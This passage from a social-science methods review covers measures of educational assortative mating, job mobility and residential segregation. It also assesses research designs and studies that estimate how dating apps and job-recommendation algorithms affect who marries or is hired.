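*Trends and Structure of Educational Assortative Mating* (Ciscato, 2026) provides the most up-to-date series, which combines odds ratios across five levels of education. Sorting was about 16% stronger in 2021–25 than in 1962–66, after peaking in 1992–96 at 22% above the 1962–66 level. The peak is suspect because the Current Population Survey, the source of the data, began recording degrees instead of years of schooling in 1992, and measured sorting jumped that year. The old question may not have reliably separated high-school dropouts from high-school graduates. When Ciscato merged these two groups, the long-run rise was smaller, and Ciscato treats that smaller figure as a lower bound on the rise.

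Educational sorting probably rose moderately between 1960 and about 1990, though the size of the rise is uncertain. After 1990 the homogamy rate drifted down and the odds ratios changed little, so there is no obvious surge in educational sorting to attribute to online dating.

### Measures based on estimated preferences

Some economists also try to estimate what people gain from each kind of marriage. In the model in *Who Marries Whom and Why* (Choo and Siow, 2006), everyone compares each type of partner with staying single, and partners can compensate each other, for example by giving up some income. Each person's payoff has a part common to everyone of their type and a random personal part. If the random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution, the common gain from a type of marriage depends on the number of such couples divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of men and women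 of those types who stayed single.

Suppose the 1,000 couples in the first example live alongside 100 single graduates and 400 single non-graduates of each sex. The ratio for two graduates is 200/100 = 2, and for two non-graduates it is 600/400 = 1.5. For each mixed kind it is 100/√(100 × 400) = 0.5. Multiplying the two same-education ratios and dividing by the two mixed ones gives 2 × 1.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 12, which is the odds ratio. If four times as many people stayed single, all the gains would fall but the 12 would not change. The level of the gains therefore measures how attractive marriage is, and the odds ratio measures sorting.

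Choo and Siow estimated the level of the gains to marriage. Between 1970 and 1980, the number of unmarried American men grew by 46% and unmarried women by 39%, while marriages grew by only 6.5%. They found a large fall in the gains to marriage for young adults.

Ciscato starts from the same model and breaks the table of gains into patterns. The first ranks people by education and accounts for 93% to 98% of measured sorting in every period. The rest is mostly an extra tendency to pair with someone who has exactly the same schooling. Averaged over the whole study period, both partners had only a high-school diploma in 18.5% of couples. Random pairing would have produced 11.5%, and the ranking pattern alone 15.1%.

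Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss estimated that the preference for a partner with the same education rose significantly among white Americans, especially the highly educated, but found no evidence of a rise among Black Americans. A single national figure would not show this difference.

One reason for caution about such estimates is that they depend on the assumed distribution of the random tastes. Chiappori and colleagues applied a test that does not depend on it, which shows a change in sorting only if four shares move in the same direction. In their cohorts, the share of graduate husbands with a graduate wife rose by 18 percentage points, while the share of graduate wives with a graduate husband fell by about 2. When shares move in different directions, some distributions of tastes would imply that sorting rose and others that it fell.

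The second problem matters more for the study of algorithms. The model leaves out search, so it treats everyone as able to consider everyone. If graduates mostly meet graduates, the estimate counts that as a gain from marrying a graduate. If an app changed only who met whom, the estimates would show a change in what people wanted. Cheremukhin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by basing their index on a model of search, which also counts people who looked and found nobody. Their index measures how much search patterns differ between types of people, so it is high even in a market where opposites reliably pair up. A reader has to check separately who is marrying whom.

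### Measuring labor mobility

A worker can change employer, occupation or location, so researchers measure labor mobility in several ways. The job-to-job rate is the share of employed people who work for a different employer a month or a quarter later, without unemployment in between. Occupational mobility is the share of workers whose occupation code has changed since the last survey. Researchers measure geographic mobility by counting moves between commuting areas or by calculating the distance between the old and new workplaces.

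Counting job moves does not distinguish a cashier who becomes a bank teller from one who becomes a warehouse picker. To measure how far apart two occupations are, researchers describe each as a list of tasks or skills and compare the lists. Suppose a cashier spends 60% of the day serving customers, 30% handling money and 10% lifting stock. The shares are 50%, 50% and 0% for a teller, and 5%, 5% and 90% for a picker. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the share of the working day that would go to different tasks, which is 0.2 for the move to teller and 0.8 for the move to picker. A job board that recommends vacancies close to those a person has already opened could increase the number of moves while shortening their average distance.

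Like the marriage measures, these measures can change simply because group sizes change. If young workers change employers at 3% a month and older workers at 1%, and the young fall from half of the workforce to 40%, the overall rate drops from 2.0% to 1.8% although nobody behaves differently. Small errors in coding occupations can also produce many false occupation changes. If coders misfile a random 5% of jobs in each survey, nearly 10% of the people who stayed in the same occupation will appear to have left it.

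Even an accurate job-to-job rate is hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that workers found suitable jobs at the first attempt or that they cannot find better ones. Pay helps distinguish the two, because people who could move but choose not to should earn close to the best wage they could get elsewhere.

### Measuring segregation

The standard measure of residential sorting is the dissimilarity index. It compares the share of a city's group X who live in each neighborhood with the share of its group Y who live there. The index is half the sum of the absolute differences across all neighborhoods.

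| Neighborhood | Group X | Group Y | Share of X | Share of Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| East | 100 | 100 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| South | 50 | 200 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.208 |
| West | 50 | 250 | 0.125 | 0.417 | 0.292 |

The gaps add up to 1, so the index is 0.5. Half of group X, or 200 people, would have to move for X to be spread across the city in the same way as Y. An index of 0 means an even spread, and 1 means the groups share no neighborhood.

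Like the odds ratio, the index does not change when a group grows in the same proportion everywhere. If every neighborhood had twice as many members of X, the index would still be 0.5. The isolation index, the average share of X among the neighbors of people in X, would rise from 0.57 to 0.69. The isolation index is closer to the homogamy rate because it describes what people experience, including the effect of group size.

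The index depends on how boundaries are drawn, just as measures of sorting in marriage depend on how education is categorized. If the city's statisticians merged North with West and East with South, the index would fall from 0.5 to about 0.13, but if they merged North with East and South with West, it would stay at 0.5. Comparisons over time therefore need fixed boundaries.

### How fast the totals can change

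All of these measures can describe either the stock, meaning all existing couples, jobs or households, or the flow of new ones, and the two can move very differently. Suppose that a share *r* of the stock is new each year, that new matches replace old ones at random, and that the pattern of new matches changes once and stays changed. Then after *t* years:

change in the stock = change in the flow × (1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>)

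About 2 million American couples marry each year, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. The roughly 135 million married Americans form about 67 million couples, so *r*, the ratio of new marriages to existing ones, is about 3% a year. If the share of new marriages that cross a group boundary immediately rises by one percentage point, the share of all marriages that cross it rises by 0.26 points in ten years. If the increase in new marriages is instead spread over the decade, the share of all marriages rises by only about 0.15 points.

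In January 2024, the median American employee had been with the same employer for 3.9 years, and roughly a fifth of employees had been with theirs for a year or less, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In Census Bureau surveys from the early 2020s, between about 8% and 13% of people had moved home within the past year, depending on the survey.

| | New each year | Share of a lasting change in the flow that reaches the stock in 10 years | Years until half has reached it |
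|---|---|---|---|
| Marriages | about 3% | 26% | 23 |
| Homes | about 10% | 65% | 7 |
| Jobs | about 20% | 89% | 3 |

The figures for homes and jobs are too high because the same people tend to move repeatedly. If 20% of the third of households who rent move each year, and 5% of the two-thirds who own do, the average is still 10%, but only about 57% of the change reaches the stock in ten years. In housing, this is partly offset because a family that never moves still gets new neighbors.

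Turnover limits how fast the stock changes only once the flow has changed. Where a norm holds people back, as Roland describes for slow-moving institutions, the flow may take decades to shift, and the stock would then take more time to follow.

Researchers should also expect the effect of matching algorithms to be small. These algorithms bring together perhaps a quarter of new couples. If they raised the share of mixed marriages among those couples by four percentage points, the share among all new marriages would rise by one point, and the share among all existing marriages would rise by about a quarter of a point after a decade. Older changes in who marries whom also continue to affect the share among existing marriages. If the share among new marriages shifted by five points thirty years ago, that would move the share among existing marriages by another half a point over the next ten years,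 twice as much as the algorithms would.

Data on new couples avoid this problem but need very large samples. Ciscato's five-year groups contain about 133,000 couples each, of whom only about 4,000 would have married in the past year. With simple random samples of 4,000, a comparison of two periods would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, too large to detect a one-point change. Cheremukhin and colleagues use the American Community Survey, which covers about one person in a hundred and asks respondents whether they married in the past twelve months. It should include about 20,000 newly married couples a year, and pooling five years on each side of a comparison would cut the standard error to roughly 0.2 points.

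## How can the effect of an algorithm be separated from everything else that changed?

A large enough sample of new couples can show that marriage patterns changed, but not why. As phone dating apps spread, Americans also married later, earned more degrees and became more diverse, and each of these changes could affect who marries whom. To attribute part of the change to an app, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, so every research design uses a comparison, such as another town, another group of students or the same person's previous relationship.

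### Towns that got the platform at different times

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose a dating site opens in one town, and over the next five years the share of new marriages between people with different levels of education rises there from 40% to 46%. In a second town without the site, the share rises from 44% to 48%. The estimated effect is 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points. The towns can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the site both shares would have risen by the same amount.

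In a staggered rollout, a platform reaches different places on different dates, and the places it hasn't reached yet serve as a comparison. Craigslist entered Florida's cities at different times between 2002 and 2006, and Facebook opened to American colleges school by school. Büyükeren and colleagues cite studies that used both rollouts. A change that follows the platform's arrival in city after city is harder to explain by coincidence than a change in one city.

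The order of a platform's rollout can bias comparisons between cities that got it early and cities that got it late. A company may open first in cities where young graduates are already arriving, and those cities would have changed faster anyway. Researchers therefore check whether early and late cities were changing at similar rates before the platform arrived, but this check cannot detect other differences that began at the same time as the platform.

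The estimate can also be wrong when effects build up over several years, as effects on marriage probably do. Suppose the platform raises the share of mixed marriages in a city by 1 point in its first year and by a total of 3 points by its second. City A gets the platform in 2005 and city B in 2006. Between those two years, the platform adds 1 point in B and another 2 points in A. If A serves as the comparison for B, the estimated effect is 1 − 2 = −1, although the platform raised the share in both cities. Ordinary regressions that pool all the cities and years can include such comparisons. Comparing each city only with cities that do not have the platform yet avoids this problem, but no such cities remain once the last one gets it.

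### Groups that the company courted first

Researchers could not study Tinder through a staggered rollout because anyone with a smartphone could download it as soon as it appeared in the app store, and Büyükeren and colleagues could not find out when the company had promoted it at which colleges. Instead, they used the fact that Tinder recruited its first users through fraternities and sororities, the student societies that host much of the social life at American colleges. They compared members of these societies with other students at the same college in the same semester, before and after the full launch in the summer of 2013. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected a whole campus equally.

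This comparison assumes that members and non-members would have continued to change in parallel without the launch. Because there was only one launch date, a single coincidence could break that assumption, such as a change that year in the kind of student who joined a fraternity. Büyükeren and colleagues guarded against this by estimating a separate change after the launch for each gender, race and other background category, and attributing only the remaining difference to membership.

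The comparison group used Tinder too. In 2013, a company representative at Tufts University estimated that 80% of the members there had downloaded it, compared with 40% of all undergraduates. The design therefore estimates the effect of the members' higher rate of use. If an outcome rose by 2 points more among members than in the comparison group, and the members' rate of use was 40 percentage points higher, the effect per user would be 2/0.4 = 5 points.

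That division is valid only if the app affects nobody except its users, but members also date non-members. An effect of one person's treatment on other people's outcomes is called a spillover. If Tinder raised the outcome by 4 points among members and, through them, by 2 points among everyone else, the comparison would show only half of the effect on members. If members instead drew partners away from other students, the comparison would exaggerate the effect. Büyükeren and colleagues tested for spillovers by narrowing the comparison group in steps, until it contained only students from campuses where about 2% belonged to a fraternity or sorority. The estimates stayed stable, which is good evidence against large spillovers from members to their classmates, but students on those campuses could still download the app themselves.

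### Places with different degrees of exposure

Where no group is clearly exposed or unexposed to a platform, researchers can use a dose, which is how strongly each place or group is exposed. Hwang and colleagues measured dose by how often people in each American state searched online for a platform's name in a given year. They then related it to the marriages formed in that state and year, using a regression with two-way fixed effects. This method removes each state's permanent characteristics and each year's national change, and estimates a single number for the change in the outcome per unit of dose.

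Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that this number needs a stronger assumption than most users of the method realize. Ordinary parallel trends concerns only what would have happened at a dose of zero, which is enough to compare each exposed group with an unexposed one. To compare a high dose with a low dose, a researcher must also assume that the high-dose states would have changed as the low-dose states did if they had received the low dose. Callaway and colleagues call this strong parallel trends.

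Suppose there are three equally large groups of states.

| Dose | Change in the share of mixed marriages | Effect of the dose on this group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 point | none |
| 1 | +2 points | 1 point |
| 2 | +5 points | 4 points |

The effects in the last column require only ordinary parallel trends, but the second unit of dose may add less than the 3 points they imply. If people in the high-dose states were more open to mixed marriage from the start, one unit alone might have produced 2 points there. The second unit would then have added only 2 points, and the remaining point would reflect a difference between the states, which Callaway and colleagues call selection bias. Checking the years before the launch cannot reveal this bias, because the states differ in how they respond to a dose and none of them had received one.

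A regression on the three groups gives 2 points per unit of dose. The middle group doesn't influence this figure, because its dose equals the average and the regression weights each group by how far its dose is from the average. In the example, the effect per unit of dose was 1 point in the low-dose states and 2 in the high-dose states, so the average among exposed states was 1.5. The distortion can be large in practice. When Callaway and colleagues re-analyzed a 1983 reform that affected American hospitals to different degrees, they found an average effect 50% larger than the comparable regression estimate.

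In response to this critique, Hwang and colleagues tested whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line. They also controlled for many state characteristics, including measures of racial attitudes, that might make some states respond more strongly than others. They accept that the strong parallel trends assumption remains untestable. Their dose also measures attention to a platform and only indirectly its use, so a scandal that made people look up an app would count as exposure to it.

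Another difficulty is that a state's dose changes from year to year. If an app's effect grows over time, a state with a high dose will keep changing even in a year when its dose stays the same. *Difference-in-Differences for Continuous Treatments and Instruments with Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by comparing places whose dose changed between two periods with places that began at the same dose and kept it. The method needs enough places that kept their dose, but an index of online searches rarely stays exactly the same.

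### Variation from neighboring counties

Heavy use of dating apps may be a result of the local marriage market as much as a cause of changes in it. A county with many single people will have more app users even if the apps have no effect on marriage. One solution is to use an instrument, a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing platform use.

Ershov and colleagues predict a county's online dating from the amount of online dating in counties 20 to 100 km away. If counties A, B and C lie in a row and online dating takes off in A for some local reason, people in B have more profiles to look at and are more likely to join, which makes joining more attractive in C. This chain is plausible because popular apps can show profiles from up to 160 km away. But the local conditions that started the growth in A should not extend to C, so the part of C's online dating that can be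 predicted from A's should not reflect C's own local conditions.

Suppose that counties whose neighbors do 10% more online dating do 4% more themselves and have 1% fewer marriages. If the whole difference in marriages comes from the 4%, each extra 1% of online dating reduces marriages by 0.25%. This calculation magnifies errors when the increase in the county's own online dating is small. If online dating had no effect, but a regional recession raised it throughout the area and directly reduced marriages by 0.4%, the method would yield a false effect of −0.1% for each 1% of online dating. If the county's own online dating rose by only 1% instead of 4%, the false effect would be −0.4%. An instrument that barely predicts use can therefore produce a large false effect, and a standard test found weak instruments in several of Ershov and colleagues' regressions. Their estimates at other distances,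 up to 200 km, pointed in the same direction.

They also ran a placebo test, replacing the neighboring counties with randomly chosen ones, and found no relationship. This confirms that distance matters, but it doesn't show whether online dating or something else spreads between neighbors, because randomly chosen counties don't share a regional economy either. Some of their additional instruments, such as the average income and population of the neighboring counties, are harder to defend because they would have to affect local marriages only through online dating. People commute across county lines, so a boom in the next county could easily help a local couple afford a wedding.

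Even a perfect instrument estimates the effect only for people whose decision to date online depends on whether their neighbors do. People who would have joined anyway don't affect the estimate, and the effect on them may be different.

### One person's successive relationships

A researcher can compare relationships within one person's life instead of comparing places. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 1,986 Americans about all their marriages, engagements and periods of living together, including how each relationship began. They then compared the partners a person had met online with those the same person had met offline. Upbringing and tastes that stay constant cannot explain a difference between these two groups of partners.

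Only people who have had at least one serious relationship that began online and one that began offline contribute to the estimate, so those who married their first partner and stayed married are missing. The comparison is valid only if nothing else relevant changed between relationships, but people get older, move to cities and leave marriages. Suppose that 12% of the partners people meet at 24 belong to another race, and 20% of those they meet at 34, whether they meet online or offline. If most respondents met their first partner offline and their second online, meeting online will seem to raise the share by up to 8 percentage points. Researchers can correct for age and year by including people who met both partners the same way, but they cannot correct for a change in what someone is looking for. For example, a person who decides after a divorce to find a partner of their own religion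 may go online for that reason.

### Why a fair experiment can give the wrong answer

A company or an employment service that controls the algorithm can decide at random who gets it. Randomization removes every problem described so far, because the two groups differ only by chance, but it does not remove spillovers.

Suppose 100 job seekers are competing for 50 jobs, and an employment service sends recommendations to a randomly chosen half of them. That half takes 30 of the jobs and the other half takes 20. The job-finding rates are 60% and 40%, so the measured effect is 20 percentage points. But without the recommendations, employers would still have filled all 50 jobs, with about 25 going to each half. The recommendations did not change the total number of people hired. They moved about five jobs from one half to the other, and those jobs are counted twice in the comparison, once as a gain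 and once as a loss.

The same result could also come from a real improvement. If employers would have filled only 40 of the jobs without the recommendations, each half would have taken 20. The untreated half then lost nothing, and ten more people found work. The experiment would produce the same data in both cases, because it doesn't measure how many people would have found work if nobody had received recommendations.

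*Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) collects estimates of how large such errors are on real platforms. In an auction experiment, interference between bidders made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two. In a study that randomized clusters of similar listings, the bias was almost a third of the effect.

A model based on platforms for lodging and freelance work shows that the better side to randomize depends on which side is scarce. An experimenter could highlight a random half of the jobs instead of advising random job seekers. With 100 job seekers and 50 jobs, employers fill every job whether it is highlighted or not, and the experiment correctly shows no effect. With 50 job seekers and 100 jobs, people may take 30 highlighted jobs and 20 others. That looks like a 20-point effect on the share of jobs filled, although the same 50 people would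 have found work anyway. Randomizing the job seekers would correctly show no effect. Companies often randomize only one side because it is easier, and *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) offers guidance for platforms that lack the engineering resources for more complicated experiments.

### Randomizing both sides

Most labor markets have a shortage of some workers and a surplus of others at the same time, so neither side is the right one everywhere. In a two-sided experiment, the experimenter randomizes job seekers and vacancies, and the algorithm recommends a vacancy to a person only if both are in the treated group. Le Barbanchon and colleagues tested their Swedish recommender this way, randomizing in clusters. With equal numbers in every group, the hires might look like this:

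| | Treated vacancies | Untreated vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Treated job seekers | 16 | 8 |
| Untreated job seekers | 7 | 10 |

The difference between the 16 and the 10 is 6 hires, but losses in the other two cells offset 5 of them, leaving a gain of 1. Untreated job seekers get no recommendations, so treated and untreated vacancies look the same to them. They still fill 3 fewer treated vacancies than untreated ones (7 against 10), presumably because treated job seekers got to the treated vacancies first. Treated job seekers fill 2 fewer untreated vacancies than untreated job seekers do (8 against 10), because the recommendations drew them elsewhere.

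The subtraction assumes that each cell would have had 10 hires without the algorithm, as the last cell did. That figure may be too high, because treated job seekers left some of that cell's vacancies free. If the true figure were 9.5, the gain would be 3. Johari and colleagues found in simulations that estimators designed to correct for such competition considerably reduce the bias but give somewhat noisier results. Even a precise estimate describes a market in which the algorithm could recommend only a quarter of all possible pairs.

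### Varying the share of people treated

A saturation design varies the share of people treated across regions to measure spillovers. The experimenter randomly draws a share for each region, then randomly selects that share of its job seekers to treat. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) uses this design with about 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark.

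Suppose that in the earlier market with 100 job seekers and 50 jobs, recommendations always make a person one and a half times as likely to find a job as someone without them.

| Share treated | Job-finding rate, treated | Job-finding rate, untreated | Gap | Job-finding rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 50% | | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 44% | 22 points | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
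| 75% | 55% | 36% | 18 points | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | | | 50% |

The gap between treated and untreated people stays near 20 points in every region, so an experiment in any one region would look like a success. Across regions, however, both groups do worse as the share treated rises, and the overall rate stays the same. If the recommendations created new matches, the overall rate would rise with the share treated.

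Saturation designs need regions that are separate markets. If job seekers apply across regional borders, advice in one region takes jobs from people in another, which biases the comparison. Johari and colleagues found the same limit for experiments that randomize clusters, which reduce bias only where a market divides naturally into groups that interact little. Saturation designs also need many regions. A country with 90,000 job seekers but only a few dozen regions gives a few dozen observations of the overall rate, so a small effect on the market is easy to miss. Employers who find hiring easier may also open more positions several years later, after the experiment has ended.

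### Switching a system on and off

Another way to avoid competition between treated and untreated people is to give the algorithm to everyone for a while and then take it away. Platforms do this in switchback tests, which turn a feature on and off repeatedly. Researchers can also compare outcomes before and after a court, a regulator or a budget cut ends a system that had been running for years.

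Suppose employers make 100 hires a month before the system starts, 115 while it runs and 110 after it ends. Comparing only the first two periods gives an effect of 15 hires a month. But hiring was evidently growing anyway, by about 5 per period, so a better estimate compares 115 with 105, the average of the periods before and after, which gives 10. Switching the system off as well as on makes other explanations less likely, because any other cause would have had to start and stop on the same dates.

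Studying what happens when a system is withdrawn assumes that its effect ends with it, which is often untrue for lasting institutions. If an app introduces people to partners from other backgrounds, and their families grow used to it, the share of mixed marriages could stay high after the app closes. A return to the old level would be strong evidence that the app had mattered. If the share stays high, this design cannot show whether the app had a lasting effect or something else caused the rise. The reason for the withdrawal also matters, because if an employment service drops a recommender that was not working, the timing of the withdrawal depends on the outcome being studied.

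### Simulating the market with and without the algorithm

A structural model is a set of equations for how people search and choose, with numbers estimated from data. Researchers use it to compute what would happen with and without an algorithm, so both sides of the comparison come from the same model. Cheremukhin and colleagues used such a model in their simulation that cut the effort of searching for a spouse to a third. Because a structural model can cover a whole country and include spillovers, it is the only design that can directly estimate what would happen if everyone used an algorithm that few people use today.

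A model's results depend on assumptions that the data may not settle. For example, whether a model predicts that easier search makes people pair up faster depends on the distribution of match quality that the modeler chooses. A model with an even spread and one with a Pareto distribution might both fit today's data reasonably well but give different estimates of the effect of better search. Most models also hold preferences fixed, so they leave out the possibility that an app changes what people want.

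Experiments can test a model. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, a study of job recommendations, models the value of a vacancy as depending on how much the worker would like the job and how likely an application is to succeed. Suppose one job is worth 10 to a worker, who has a 5% chance of getting it, and another is worth 6, with a 20% chance. The expected gains are 0.5 and 1.2, so the second is the better recommendation, even if the worker would click on the first. The study then tests the model's predictions in two randomized experiments with the French public employment service. A model's simulations of larger changes are more credible if it correctly predicts the results of an experiment that was not used to estimate it, but an experiment on a few people cannot confirm what the model implies for a whole country.

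### What changes everywhere at once

Comparisons between regions miss any effect that all the regions share. Suppose dating apps make mixed couples more visible, and this raises the share of mixed marriages by 2 percentage points in every state. In the states where people use the apps most, the share rises by 1 point more. A comparison between states finds only the extra 1 point. Year fixed effects remove the other 2 points along with every other national change, and the data don't show how much of that national change came from the apps.

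Spillovers can occur between states as well as between job seekers, so a regional comparison can show an effect where there is none nationally. If a job platform helps 100 workers move from one state to another, the first state loses 100 workers and the second gains 100. Comparing the two changes gives a difference of 200 workers, although the national total has not changed.

A national launch makes a platform's effect harder to isolate, because it leaves no unexposed group. Hwang and colleagues note that every American state was exposed once a dating platform had launched across the country. In the example with three doses, without the states at dose 0, a researcher can see that the share rose by 3 points more at dose 2 than at dose 1, but not whether dose 1 had any effect. The researcher can draw a line through the observed doses and extend it back to zero, but there are no data in the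 range that the extension covers. Other countries could serve as a comparison, but there are few of them, and they differ in many ways besides their apps.

### Age, period and cohort

Without an unexposed group, researchers often compare generations or decades. Suppose surveys find these shares of married people whose spouse has a different level of education:

| | Age 30 | Age 40 |
|---|---|---|
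| 2012 | 20% | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% | 22% |

Several explanations fit all four numbers exactly. One is that something that happened between 2012 and 2022, such as the spread of apps, raised the share by 6 points at every age, while the share falls by 4 points between ages 30 and 40. A second is that the decade changed nothing, but people born ten years later are 6 points more likely to have such a marriage throughout their lives, and the share rises by 2 points between ages 30 and 40. A third is that being born ten years later adds 4 points, the decade adds 2, and age makes no difference.

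A person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so any trend across ages can be rewritten as a combination of trends across years and generations. More data of the same kind would not separate them. Dating apps make these trends especially easy to confuse, because they arrived in one period and spread first among one generation while its members were at the age when people look for partners. Additional information, such as who in each generation met a partner through an app, can separate the trends.

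Marriage data on younger generations are also distorted because some people who will marry have not done so yet. People born in 1992 who had married by 2022 were at most 30 at their wedding. Those who marry later tend to have more education, so the early marriages are not a representative sample of the generation's eventual marriages.

### When short-run results mislead

Experiments usually last weeks or months, but marriages and careers last decades, so researchers rely on proxies such as clicks, messages, first dates or job interviews. A proxy predicts the lasting outcome only if the algorithm affects that outcome entirely through the proxy, and if the usual link between the two still holds. In the simple search model, easier search breaks that link because people who become choosier may view twice as many profiles without forming more couples.

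Timing can mislead in the same way. Suppose 300 of 1,000 app users marry within three years, compared with 240 of 1,000 similar people without the app, and 700 in each group have married after ten years. A three-year study would find an effect of 6 percentage points, although the app only made some marriages happen sooner. Short studies can also miss effects that have not yet appeared. Ershov and colleagues relate online dating in one year to marriages in the next, partly because a survey of American residents found a median time until marriage of one to two years. This comparison misses couples who take longer. A change in what families accept would take even longer to appear, because it would depend on the experience of couples who have already married.

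### What each design can identify

The table takes each design's main assumption as given.

| Design | What it can identify | Effect on a whole local market? | Effect on the whole country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Effect of getting the platform earlier instead of later | Yes, if the places are separate markets | No |
| Groups targeted at launch | Effect of one group's extra exposure | No | No |
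| Continuous dose | Effect of each dose compared with none, or, with strong parallel trends, of a higher dose compared with a lower one | Yes, if the places are separate markets | No |
| Instrument from neighboring counties | Effect of the use that neighbors' use brings about | Yes, if the counties are separate markets | No |
| One person's successive relationships | Difference between the partners a person meets online and offline | No | No |
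| Randomizing one side | Advantage of treated people over untreated people | Only if the other side is plentiful | No |
| Randomizing both sides | Gain for treated pairs, and how much of it came from others | Approximately | No |
| Saturation design | Effects on treated and untreated people at each share treated | Yes | Only if the regions together behave like the country |
| System switched on and off | Effects that begin and end with the system | Yes | Yes, if the switch was national |
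| Structural model | Any effect that the model includes | Yes, if the model is right | Yes, if the model is right |

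## Has online dating changed who marries whom?

Three American studies address this question directly, and their findings on race conflict. Hwang and colleagues compared states by how often people searched for each dating platform, and found fewer same-race marriages where Tinder was popular. Ershov and colleagues used online dating in nearby counties as an instrument, and found more same-race couples where people used phone apps heavily. Cheremukhin and colleagues used marriage data to estimate a model of how people search for partners, and found that sorting hardly changed while online dating spread.

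### Eleven platforms, 2008 to 2018

Hwang and colleagues used American Community Survey data on 766,074 household heads who married between 2008 and 2018. About 88% had a spouse of the same race, ranging from 91% of White respondents to 48% of American Indian and Alaska Native respondents. Only 44% had a spouse with the same level of education, measured in five levels. Hwang and colleagues estimated the effects of all eleven platforms together. The table shows the change in each share, in percentage points, when searches for a platform rise by one standard deviation.

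| Platform | Race filter | Same-race marriages | Same-education marriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | None | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| eHarmony | Paying subscribers only | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Match.com | Paying subscribers only | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Zoosk | Yes | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Coffee Meets Bagel | Yes | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The other six platforms had no clear effect on either share. Only Coffee Meets Bagel had a statistically significant effect on the share of same-education marriages. Tinder seemed to reduce that share by 1.1 points when it was the only platform in the regression, but the effect disappeared once the other ten were included. The estimated effect in a study of one platform can therefore include the effects of its rivals, or of the kind of place where people use such platforms.

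Race filters only partly explain the differences between platforms in the race column. Match.com and Zoosk have a race filter and were associated with more same-race marriages, while Tinder has none and was associated with fewer. But eHarmony also sells a race filter, and it was associated with fewer. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the platforms' users also differ, since people open to interracial marriage may prefer some platforms for reasons unrelated to filters.

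The Tinder estimate is the largest and one of the least certain. Its standard error is about 0.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.9 points to almost no effect. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, or at the 5% level when Tinder is the only platform in the regression. Hwang and colleagues estimated 22 effects, two for each platform, so a few should look significant by chance. They applied a strict correction for multiple testing to their tests of whether the effects were linear, but not to the effects themselves. With that correction, none of the race effects would be significant.

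Several checks support the Tinder result. The estimate stays at 0.9 points when the sample covers only the years around Tinder's launch. It is larger for people with internet access at home and for people born after 1980, as expected if the app were the cause. Before 2013, the quarter of states where Tinder later became most popular had the same trend in same-race marriage as the rest. After the launch their trend differed, but only one of the yearly estimates is significant on its own, and the difference is weaker when the top half of states is used instead of the top quarter.

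The effects look too large for the number of couples the platforms bring together. In a 2022 survey by Hwang and colleagues, Americans aged 31 to 51 had met about a quarter of their serious partners through online dating. Zoosk accounted for only 2% of the relationships that started online, or about 0.5% of all serious relationships. For Zoosk to raise the same-race share by half a point, all of its couples would have to be same-race, and everyone in them would have to have married someone of another race without it. Tinder accounted for 20% of the relationships that started online, or 5% of the total. For Tinder to lower the same-race share by 0.9 points, its couples would have to be same-race 18 percentage points less often than they would otherwise have been. Tinder's share of recent marriages is probably higher than 5%, which would make the required gap smaller. Platforms may also influence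 people who never use them, for example by making mixed couples more familiar. But states where people search for Zoosk may differ from other states in ways that the controls miss.

Hwang and colleagues calculate that 0.9 points is nearly 30% of the three-point fall in same-race marriage between 2008 and 2018. They treat Tinder's growth as a rise of one standard deviation in the Tinder index. But the index is zero until 2013, and an index that starts at zero and then jumps in every state will typically rise by more than one and a half standard deviations. The same calculation would then attribute about half of the fall to Tinder, which is even harder to believe of an app that led to so few marriages.

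Hwang and colleagues describe their findings more cautiously in the later version of their paper. In September 2025, they wrote that sudden shifts in popularity let them "identify the causal impact of online dating platforms", and they estimated Tinder's effect at 1 point. The May 2026 version uses the same 766,074 people, but its abstract reports only "sizable TWFE coefficients linking platform exposure to interracial marriage", from two-way fixed effects (TWFE) models. They also treat search volume as a measure of attention, not use, and say any causal interpretation depends on strong parallel trends. They still conclude that Tinder and eHarmony increased interracial marriage.

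### Who uses a race filter

The American Community Survey does not record how couples met, so Hwang and colleagues used their own survey of White and Black respondents to study filters. Of those who had tried online dating, 59% had filtered by age, 47% by distance, 23% by race and 15% by education. People with a stronger stated preference for a partner of their own race were more likely to use the race filter, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of preference. People in densely populated places were also more likely to use it, perhaps because they still had plenty of profiles left after filtering.

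Hwang and colleagues compared the partners of 402 people who had been in at least two serious relationships. Nationally, partners met online were 3 percentage points less likely to be of the same race than partners met offline, a difference within the margin of error. In the more densely populated half of the states, the gap was 9 points, though significant only at the 10% level. It disappeared among people whose preference for their own race was one standard deviation above average.

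In the less densely populated states, meeting online made no overall difference to the chance of having a same-race partner, but race filters seemed to matter a great deal. The effect of meeting online on that chance was 33 points higher among people who had used a race filter than among those who had not. Nearly all of that difference came from filter users with a strong preference for their own race. People who had the preference but did not use a filter were no more likely to find a same-race partner online. This is roughly what the two-group search model predicts, because a filter lets people act on a preference that would otherwise take many more searches to satisfy.

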